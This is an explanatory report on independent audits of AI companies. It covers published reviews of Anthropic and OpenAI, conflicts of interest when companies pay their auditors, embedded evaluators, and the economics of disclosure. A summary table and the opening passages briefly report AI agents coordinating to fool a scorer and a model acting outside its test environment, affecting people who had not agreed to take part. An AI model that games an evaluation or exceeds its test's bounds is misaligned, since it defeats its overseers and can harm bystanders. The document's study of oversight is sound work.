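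Anthropic had already mentioned the underlying faults in documents about its models, but AISI showed that they could have consequences outside a test. Its testing also showed that testers can do harm themselves, because it affected people who had not agreed to take part. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic's own four incidents also came from a setup mistake in tests built by an outside partner.

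### What the outsiders added

| Review | Question | Access | Who paid | Result | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA on HireVue, 2021 | Are certain ready-made assessments fair? | Documents and interviews | HireVue | Broadly favourable, on a narrow use | Publicised the result |
| Wilson and colleagues on pymetrics, 2021 | Does the code carry out the promised fairness check? | Source code | pymetrics | Yes | Marketed it as a third-party audit |
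| Murphy and colleagues on Facebook, 2020 | How do its policies and products affect civil rights? | Staff and company information | Facebook | Progress in some areas, serious failures in others | Accepted some recommendations, kept the disputed posts |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2026 | Does the evidence show that misalignment risk is low? | Internal version of the risk report | No fee under METR's usual policy | Risk probably low, but the case for it inadequate | Allowed publication without redactions |
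| METR and Redwood researchers on OpenAI, August 2026 | What did the agents do, and why? | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site | No fee, but free use of models | Mass coordination to fool a scorer | Supplied more data, used the findings in its own report |
| CAISI and AISI on OpenAI, 2025 | Can attackers get past the safeguards? | Early versions and released products | Governments | Several working attacks | Fixed flaws, one set within a day |
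| AISI on Mythos 5, 2026 | How well can the model hack? | Model without its security safeguards | Government | Actions outside the test in 9 of 43 attempts | Published its own analysis |

The pymetrics audit confirmed the company's claim, which was useful to anyone who doubted it, but it didn't reveal a problem. The reviews of Anthropic produced more new information. Without them, the public would not have known about the miscounted survey answer, or that the examples Anthropic withheld made its monitoring look worse.

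It is harder to tell what the outside investigators added to what OpenAI would have disclosed anyway. One of them recalls on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their work began a week before OpenAI revealed key details of the incident in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The company later published its own report, which drew partly on theirs. OpenAI might have disclosed much of the same information alone, but readers would then have had to rely on its account of the agents' motives, and it had an obvious interest in what those motives were found to be.

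Companies acted quickly when a reviewer gave them a specific fault, such as a vulnerability in ChatGPT Agent. They were also willing to correct a document or hand over more data. None of these reviews is known to have made a company cancel a product or delay a model. METR never recommended that Anthropic stop using the models it reviewed, and had little reason to because it thought the risk was low. Its reviews have therefore not yet tested what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous.

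### The reviews nobody can count

These cases all became public, so they are a poor sample of outside reviews in general. Outsiders can't tell how many other reviews companies have kept confidential.

Withholding even a modest number of reviews could make AI companies look better than they are. Suppose companies commission ten reviews, five favourable and five unfavourable. If they publish all the favourable ones and only one unfavourable one, the public sees five favourable reviews out of six, although half of the ten reviews were unfavourable.

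When companies choose which reviews to publish, they don't necessarily favour praise. Facebook published an audit that severely criticised it, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but didn't. Yet in each of its May, October and November reviews of Anthropic, METR criticised the company's reasoning or raised a warning but agreed that the risk was low. The simplest explanation is that the risk really was low each time. But a company would also find a review like that much easier to publish than one that concluded its models were dangerous.

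Companies also choose whether to invite reviewers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Published reviews cannot show whether developers that invite no reviewers are more careful than these four or much less careful.

Government tests have a milder version of the same problem. Much of what is known about OpenAI's fixes comes from the company itself, which can choose which ones to describe. It would have less reason to announce a weakness that AISI had reported if it had decided not to fix it.

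Reviewers may also soften what they publish to avoid frightening companies away. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions in their report on OpenAI, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's practice of stating whether a company redacted anything important helps readers judge published reports. Readers could count the unpublished ones only if each review were announced when it started, before anyone knew the result.

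## Can an auditor that the company chooses and pays be independent?

An auditor can do honest work for the company that pays it, but this arrangement, called the auditee-pays model, rewards leniency, and readers of an audit report can rarely tell whether the auditor was lenient. In the best experiment on the model, which studied pollution audits in India, auditors paid by the companies they audited often filed false reports. They reported far more truthfully when someone else chose and paid them.

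### How the incentive works

Suppose the company that sells the hiring tool wants a bias audit. It asks several firms for proposals, picks one, agrees with it on what to test, and keeps the right to decide whether to publish the report. The auditor then finds a problem that it could fairly call either serious or minor. It may lose next year's contract if it calls the problem serious, and it risks nothing by calling it minor unless somebody checks.

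A company that chooses its auditor can get a favorable report without asking anyone to lie. If the criteria are vague, ten honest firms might disagree about an AI tool, with three willing to pass it and seven not. A company that asks around before signing can hire one of the three. That firm would report its honest opinion, but readers would not know that seven others would have refused to pass the tool. Over time, the lenient firms would win more work.

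A client that mainly wants a favourable report also has little reason to pay for thorough testing, so a firm that tests less can charge less and win the contract.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that the money at stake matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

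### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send the readings to the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently reported some measurements they had not taken.

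Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits in two regions to a different system for two years.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 | A central fund, about $900 |
| Re-checks | None that the auditors knew about | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
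| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from about $700 for the least accurate auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the usual system, false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

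Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, they still found that it reported more truthfully about the plants that had not hired it. The reform therefore did not work just by bringing in more honest firms.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system about six months after the last audit visits, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Those plants had good reason to improve because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include having their electricity cut off, for plants far over the limit.

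Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that each change depended on the others. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and re-checks alone would leave auditors hoping the plant would rehire them. Random assignment without a decent fee would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements. Some evidence, though not from the random comparison, suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate benefit.

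### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is that certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off did little while the plants still chose and paid their auditors. A company that defends its auditor by citing the firm's qualifications has not addressed the concern that the company chooses and pays that firm.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's audit market was so bad that a plant could reportedly buy a report for $200 to $300, and nothing comparable has come out about AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

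Pollution is also easier to re-check. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but no such measurement can show whether Jurkovic and colleagues at METR were right that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low, because that was a judgement about an argument. Two honest reviewers could disagree about it, so there would be no clear basis for paying auditors for "accuracy".

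Bias audits of hiring tools are more like the Indian case. They produce a number, such as the ratio of two groups' pass rates, and companies want that ratio to be at least four-fifths, or 0.8. A regulator could send a second auditor to recalculate a random sample of the results. Researchers could also look for the Indian pattern in published audits, where a surprising number of ratios just above 0.8 would be suspicious.

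Finally, the plants cleaned up because a regulator with real powers now had reports it could use. An honest AI audit may change much less if it goes only to the company's managers, or to a public that cannot act on it.

### Enron and the reform of financial auditing

Financial auditing provides both the standard warning about auditors paid by their clients and the best reason not to dismiss them. The warning is Enron, a US energy company that hid debts and overstated its profits until it collapsed in late 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

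These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. A large firm can truthfully say it doesn't depend on any one client, but the partners who handle that client may depend on it heavily, and Enron mattered a great deal to Andersen's Houston office. Andersen also had a reputation to protect, which should have made it careful. But clients deserted the firm in early 2002, around the time prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. It was already falling apart when a jury convicted it that June, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it.

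Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and gave the job of hiring and overseeing the auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. It also required lead audit partners to rotate, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect, investigate and fine audit firms.

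However, Congress did not change the payment model, so companies still pay their auditors and can replace them. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but the proposal failed. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Investors rely on financial audits every day, even though companies choose and pay their auditors. Few investors would prefer unaudited accounts, although some audits fail badly. EY, for example, approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion was probably missing.

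Client payment probably does less harm in financial auditing because many other things restrain the auditor. Listed companies must have an audit, so they can change auditor but cannot skip the audit. Detailed accounting rules make a lenient opinion easier to recognise, inspectors read the auditor's files, and investors can sue. A company that hires a firm to audit its AI also pays its own auditor, but usually without most of these restraints. The comparison with financial auditing therefore supports client-paid AI audits only if similar restraints apply to them.

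### Evaluators inside the company

To address the problem of access, Anthropic's chief executive asked every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to doing this, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he made such embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

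Apollo Research, which tests AI models for other organisations, argues for such deep access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might also do harm inside the company long before its public release, and much of the risk depends on monitoring and procedures that a test of the model cannot reveal. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face example is hard to dismiss.

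Krywko collected objections for Scientific American in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators with a badge and a desk to start going to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it harder to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

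Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. That is hard to reconcile with keeping evaluators at a distance, since an evaluator who talks to engineers every day will learn more but will probably also like them more. A company could limit the damage by rotating evaluators and by having colleagues who have never worked on site write or approve the conclusions. Neither step would remove the problem, but evaluators who refused to go inside would depend on what the company chose to send them.

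Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so its evaluators have only the rights the company agreed to give them. Gyges (2026) stresses this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. The kind of law Amodei now wants could fix this if it also stopped the company from choosing its evaluator.

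### The right to redact

Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic's evaluators may publish their findings, but the company may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to withhold information has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

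Chiodo's position goes too far. A report that explained how to evade a company's monitoring could help criminals, and no developer would give outsiders full access if they could publish whatever they saw. Edwards objects more persuasively that the ban on hiding unfavourable findings works well only when those findings are separate from confidential information, and the two often overlap. A finding that a monitoring system misses certain attacks is unfavourable, proprietary and security-sensitive, and the company decides how to classify it.

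METR's November assessment of Anthropic is an early test. Anthropic made heavy redactions, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is commercial as well as a matter of safety, much as Edwards predicted. But the ban on hiding bad news seems to have held for the conclusions, since METR still published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

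This right to disclose redactions may be the most useful term in the agreement, because it lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. A stronger version would let someone the company did not choose, such as a government institute, read the full report and settle disputes about redactions.

### Evaluators that refuse the money

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations, with a little income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it declines gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still gets free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant, and still needs their cooperation.

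Even when a company has no fee to withhold, it can still put pressure on an auditor by withholding access. METR was unusually open about the effects of this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot study with four developers. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

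METR writes that it offered this silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety. Most editors would cut such claims too, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss because customers and regulators would find them useful.

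Gyges adds that the ties are personal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent at all, which is hard to reconcile with METR's critical October review. Personal ties could still matter, because a reviewer who is willing to criticise a friend's argument can be slow to suspect the friend of hiding something.

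Some closeness between auditors and AI companies may be unavoidable. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explains that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to recruit people who could otherwise work at those companies, and pay them enough to join.

Anthropic has also chosen an evaluator that it will pay, the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

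A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably pass that test. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Andersen could have passed the test too, and the payments could matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, than to Accenture as a whole. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer regardless of the evaluation fee.

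### Taking payment and choice away from the company

In a pooled system, companies pay into a common fund and the fund pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to explore such alternatives urgently. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors with money that doesn't come directly from the client, but the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test a levy on the plants. The PCAOB is a better precedent for a levy, because listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee.

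If four or five developers supplied nearly all the money in a fund for frontier AI audits, one that disliked its audit could threaten the scheme by leaving. Payments would have to be compulsory, and someone other than the developers would have to run the fund. Pooling also achieves little if the company still picks its auditor, because an auditor paid by the fund would want to be chosen again just as much as one paid by the company.

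Random assignment directly addresses auditors' incentive to be lenient, because a lenient reputation no longer wins them business. It worked in Gujarat partly because the audits were standard and dozens of firms could do them. A regulator could copy it fairly closely for bias audits of hiring tools. But frontier AI has only a handful of qualified evaluators, with different specialities, so random assignment might send experts in biological weapons to investigate a cybersecurity failure.

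An independent body could instead match auditors to developers by expertise and appoint them for several years, without letting the developer dismiss them. This would give up the protection of random assignment, but the company would still neither choose the auditor nor decide whether to keep it, which is probably what matters most. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder measure, standard contract terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These terms would be easier to introduce but would still let the company make the initial choice of auditor.

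### Disclosure, cooling-off and accreditation

Disclosing financial ties is the easiest remedy, and there are few good arguments against it. Few of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues graded included any such information. Disclosure should cover free use of models and close personal ties as well as fees. But it doesn't weaken the auditor's incentive to please the company. A reader who learns that the company paid $500,000 for an audit still has to guess how much the money affected the result.

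Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They address a less obvious conflict of interest: an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient now. Sarbanes-Oxley disqualifies an audit firm if someone who worked on a client's audit takes certain senior finance jobs at that client within a year. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

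A long wait before former employees of developers could audit anyone would be a bigger problem in AI because so few people can do the work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Many such experts work at the developers, so a narrower rule would exclude fewer of them. It could bar people from reviewing their former employer or their own past work for a year or two, but let them review the employer's competitors if they disclose the connection.

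Under accreditation, an outside body would certify that auditors are competent, perhaps with different grades and specialities, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This could keep out firms that know nothing about AI, and a few US states have begun planning registries. But accreditation has a poor record on conflicts of interest, since the Gujarat auditors had certificates and Andersen's accountants had licences.

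It may also be too early to define competence for auditors. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies do not yet make standard claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accreditation scheme built now could certify that auditors can follow an inadequate procedure. This is less of a worry for audits of bias and ordinary security, where the methods are older.

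### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors themselves. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would give accreditation the force it lacked in Gujarat, where the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors but had no routine way to find them until the researchers introduced re-checks.

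The oversight body could re-check an auditor's tests of a particular model if the developer keeps the exact version tested. It could repeat a random sample of the tests, without warning, and compare the results. To check a long argument about catastrophic risk, it would have to read the auditor's working papers and judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. It would need the unredacted material, so one more group of people would have access to the developer's secrets.

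A body like this could make the auditee-pays model tolerable, much as inspection does in financial auditing. An auditor tempted to please its client would know that someone with no stake in the contract might repeat the work. That protection depends on the inspectors being independent themselves. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues would like AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are. If most of that money came from AI companies that could withdraw it, the people checking the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

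## Why do so few companies seek or disclose outside checks?

Most companies probably gain less from an outside audit than it costs them. Companies also lose little by staying silent, because outsiders can't tell a company that hid bad audit results from one that never commissioned an audit. The basic economic theory of disclosure predicts instead that almost every company would publish its results. The ways AI departs from that theory help separate the plausible explanations from the weak ones, though some explanations are still guesses about companies' motives.

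### Why silence should look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may label it exactly, vaguely or not at all, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. They assume a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the exact number, even when it is low.

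Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to reveal. Buyers suspect the worst about anything he leaves out, so he does best to reveal everything. The result holds only if communication is free and buyers can detect that he is withholding something.

The same reasoning applies to a market with many companies. Suppose the quality of their AI is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers expect 50 and pay 50, so any company above 50 can earn more by publishing an audit. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average only 25, and those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company is silent.

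*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this result, several of which do not hold for AI. There is no single agreed measure of an AI system's quality, a company may not know how good its own system is, and buyers may never consider what a company's silence implies.

The prediction can fail even for much simpler products. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Mathios, who found that many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the label until US law required it, although measuring and printing it would have cost them little. When the law took effect, the fattiest of these dressings lost significant sales, so buyers had evidently not been assuming the worst about unlabeled dressings.

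### What an audit costs and what it earns

Now suppose commissioning and publishing an audit costs a company *c*, in the same units as quality and price. Let *t* be the quality at which a company earns the same whether or not it publishes. If it publishes, it earns *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, it earns the average quality of the silent companies, which is *t*/2 because their quality is spread evenly between 0 and *t*. The two are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so every company with quality below 2*c* stays silent.

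This assumes that buyers are suspicious of companies that publish nothing. If buyers instead treat a silent company as average and pay it 50, a company publishes only when its quality is above 50 + *c*, where *c* is the cost of publishing.

| Cost of audit and disclosure | Silent companies if buyers are suspicious | Silent companies if buyers assume silence means average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% |
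| 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 30 | 60% | 80% |
| 50 | All | All |

An audit's cost matters only relative to its reward. Suppose an audit costs 5 and buyers are suspicious, but they care so little about AI quality that each extra point of it raises the price by only a tenth of a point. The threshold then rises from 10 to 100, and no company publishes. Weak demand can therefore deter disclosure as much as a very expensive audit.

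For frontier developers, the fee is probably small. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits are costly, and more so at higher levels of assurance, but *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) calls the cost minimal for the few companies that spend millions or even billions on training models. The fee is only part of *c*, however. Staff have to answer the auditor's questions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power. The company may also have to delay a release, and it risks a leak or an embarrassing finding.

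It may be reasonable for some companies not to disclose. In the example with suspicious buyers and a cost of 10, 80% of companies publish, at an average cost of 8 across all companies. Buyers still pay 50 on average, so the audits mostly move money from worse companies to better ones. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concludes that a free market produces more disclosure than is best for society, and finds no support for making disclosure compulsory.

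Jovanovic cautions that this conclusion seems to depend on special features of the model, particularly its assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their products. AI companies can exaggerate, and outsiders often can't check their claims. The example also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers. If an audit leads a company to fix a biased hiring tool, job applicants benefit, but they don't pay the company for it.

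### Hiding among companies that have no audit

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's future earnings. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, summarise one answer. If some sellers don't know their own quality, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one of them.

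Suppose publishing is free, but a quarter of companies, good and bad alike, have no audit, and buyers can't tell which. An audited company then publishes only if it scored above about 33. The half of the market that publishes nothing consists of the quarter with no audit, who average 50, and the quarter hiding low scores, who average about 17. Buyers pay these companies their combined average of about 33, so a company with a lower score gains nothing by publishing.

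If 90% of companies have no audit, a company that scored below about 49 on its own audit can hide the result by not mentioning it. The rarer audits are, the less reason readers have to take silence as a sign of a bad result, which helps keep audits rare. Outside checks on AI are at least this uncommon in public documents, and readers have no general register where they can look for missing reports.

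Similar reasoning applies to the decision to commission an audit. Suppose no company has one, buyers pay everyone 50, and the company doesn't know its own score. It has an even chance of scoring above 50, in which case it publishes the result and earns 75 on average. Otherwise it hides the result and still earns 50. The audit therefore raises its expected income from 50 to 62.5, and is worth buying only if it costs less than 12.5. If audits cost more than that, no company would commission one to earn more from buyers, and buyers could infer nothing about a company's score from the lack of a published audit.

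If the company had to publish whatever the auditor found, its expected income would be 50, the same as without an audit. It might still pay for an audit to find and fix faults, but not to impress buyers. A duty to publish can therefore reduce the number of audits. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it must disclose all of them. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, nevertheless concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they learn, because the freedom to hide bad results gives them too much reason to gather information, though excessive auditing is not currently a problem in AI.

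US health insurance provides direct evidence that organisations hide assessments they already have. Jin, who co-wrote the review, studied health maintenance organisations, a type of insurance plan, and found that only half disclosed their quality through the national certifier. Some of the others had been assessed and then told the certifier to withhold the results, so the cost of the assessment could not explain why they didn't disclose. The plans that disclosed were better on average, but some that didn't were as good as some that did.

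Auditors' prices can also keep audits rare. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a certifier with no competitors makes the most money from a precise, expensive certificate that only some sellers buy. A regulator could get more information to buyers with a cruder certificate that more sellers would want. Consistent with this, only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which uses a scale of around 20 steps, while the simpler Energy Star label covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. A simple audit of hiring tools might likewise be used more widely than a thorough one, if it measured something that mattered to applicants.

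### Trade secrets and security

Secrecy is a better reason for a company to keep an audit private than to refuse one. The public learns nothing from a private audit, but the company's engineers may still fix the faults it finds.

Companies have legitimate concerns about secrecy, since an auditor may see code, unreleased products or ways around a model's safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outsider may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly, because doing so would reveal sensitive techniques or require systems that the developer cannot share securely. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, which is direct evidence that these concerns limit what the public sees.

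But companies in other industries share secrets with outsiders under carefully controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues list financial auditors, potential buyers of the company, testing laboratories and penetration testers, who try to break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Soder and Oueslati, writing for the think tank Interface, add that EU law requires yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms, whose technology is also sensitive.

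Commercial secrecy cannot explain why so many companies disclose nothing, because a company could publish its auditor's name, the audit's scope and the overall conclusion without giving away anything useful to a competitor.

### Findings that could end up in court

An audit creates a written record. If the hiring-tool company's auditor reports that the tool rejects too many older applicants, a rejected applicant's lawyer may try to obtain the report. A company that knew about the problem and did nothing may look worse in court than one that never checked. The finding could also contradict the company's earlier claim that it had tested the tool for bias, which might interest investors and consumer protection agencies.

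These are good reasons to worry about both commissioning an audit and publishing it, but that they deter companies is an inference. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 84% of the 50 large companies they studied mentioned the risk of breaking legal or regulatory requirements, or of related liability, in their formal reports. This shows that the general worry is common, but not that it led any of them to turn down an audit.

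An audit can also help the company in court. Brundage and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows what courts will consider reasonable care in using frontier AI, so a company benefits from a record that it followed a recognised outside review. Such a record probably helps if the audit was favourable, or if it was unfavourable and the company acted on it. But the company has to decide whether to commission an audit before it knows what the auditor will find.

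Brundage and colleagues also recommend "safe harbors", rules that would protect people from legal action over safety research and auditing done in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practice. This protection matters most to outsiders who work without an invitation. Someone who tries to get past a chatbot's safeguards may be breaking its terms of service, and the company could close the person's account or sue.

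Hired auditors have permission to test, so their main legal risk is instead that people who relied on a careless audit may sue them. Shielding them from such claims would make the work more attractive but would remove one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a "liability gap", where an injured person has nobody to hold responsible. That could happen if the law excused the auditor and the developer could then escape blame by pointing to the audit.

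Even if auditors were protected, an audit could still harm the company that commissioned it. Lawmakers could bar voluntary audits from being used against companies in court, which would probably encourage more companies to commission them. But rejected applicants would then lose what might be their best evidence.

### No agreed standard and few auditors

A company gains little from passing a test that readers don't understand. Dranove and Jin list unclear standards among the reasons sellers don't disclose. The Frontier Model Forum reports that frontier AI has no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so assessors design their tests differently and the results are hard to compare.

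The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse for companies that use more ordinary AI. The hiring-tool company could have an auditor apply the four-fifths rule, which is imperfect but widely understood. Even a frontier developer could ask an auditor to check its published claims. If it says staff review every serious incident within a day, an auditor can check the records without waiting for an international standard.

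Reporting standards may affect whether companies publish audits more than whether they commission them. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that the main standards for sustainability reports focus on subjects such as climate change and labour conditions, and do not yet deal specifically with AI. Companies are supposed to report material information, meaning information that could reasonably influence readers' decisions. A company that has audited one minor AI tool could honestly conclude that the audit doesn't belong in its annual report.

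Auditors for frontier AI models are in short supply. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people know both how to draw out a model's abilities and a specialist field such as biosecurity. It adds that third-party assessment cannot grow enough without a clear way to pay for it.

Soder and Oueslati reply that demand for assessors has to come first. In March 2025, while the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, they proposed that developers should have to get an outside assessment unless a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. New firms would then know they had a market. Developers also couldn't use a shortage of assessors as an excuse without first looking for one. The rule would need careful policing, though, because a developer that wanted no assessor could search half-heartedly or reject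 qualified candidates.

### Customers and investors who do not ask

Small customers have little power to demand an audit. Soder and Oueslati note that carmakers can usually insist on certificates from their suppliers, while European start-ups have to accept a large AI developer's terms or go without its models. A big employer could refuse to buy a hiring tool that had no bias audit, but a small one would probably take what the seller offered.

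Published ratings don't always sway customers, either. Dranove and Jin report that when retired US government employees could see ratings of health insurance plans, only 0.7% switched plans because of them. Ratings had more effect when they contradicted people's expectations. One study estimated that a hospital scoring far below its expected rating stood to lose $1.4 million a year. A company with a good reputation may therefore think it has more to lose than to gain from an audit.

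Investors could ask for outside checks more often. Even the questions that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest they ask companies are not directly about outside audits. But shareholder pressure can work, as it did with Microsoft's human rights assessment. Insurers might eventually have more influence. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, and suggest that audits could give insurers the information they need to cover it. A company that could get insurance only if it was audited would have a clear financial reason to pay for an audit.

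### Doubt about passing

In a 2026 survey of 950 US business leaders by the consultancy Grant Thornton, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* also reports that only about one in five organisations had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident, and that 48% of boards had set no expectations for AI governance. Directors who have not decided what good governance means are unlikely to ask an outsider to check it.

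The 78% includes anyone who was only fairly confident of passing, and 90 days is a short time to prepare for any audit. Grant Thornton also advises companies on AI, so it benefits if executives worry about their governance. The reported results do not show that doubt stopped anyone from commissioning an audit.

Still, the finding undermines an important assumption in Grossman's example, that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Many companies may be silent because they don't know how they would score, rather than because they know they would score badly. Those companies would learn the most from an audit. They could ask for a private one first, although that would also let them keep the result secret.

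### Why a good result may stay private too

The theory assumes that a company with good news wants to publish it. Dranove and Jin describe several exceptions. In one, a company withholds a good result because it fears that people will then expect it to publish next year's, which could be worse. AI developers have particular reason for this fear, because each new model can do more harm than the last if its safeguards fail. A developer that published three good audits and then stopped would attract more suspicion than one that had never published any.

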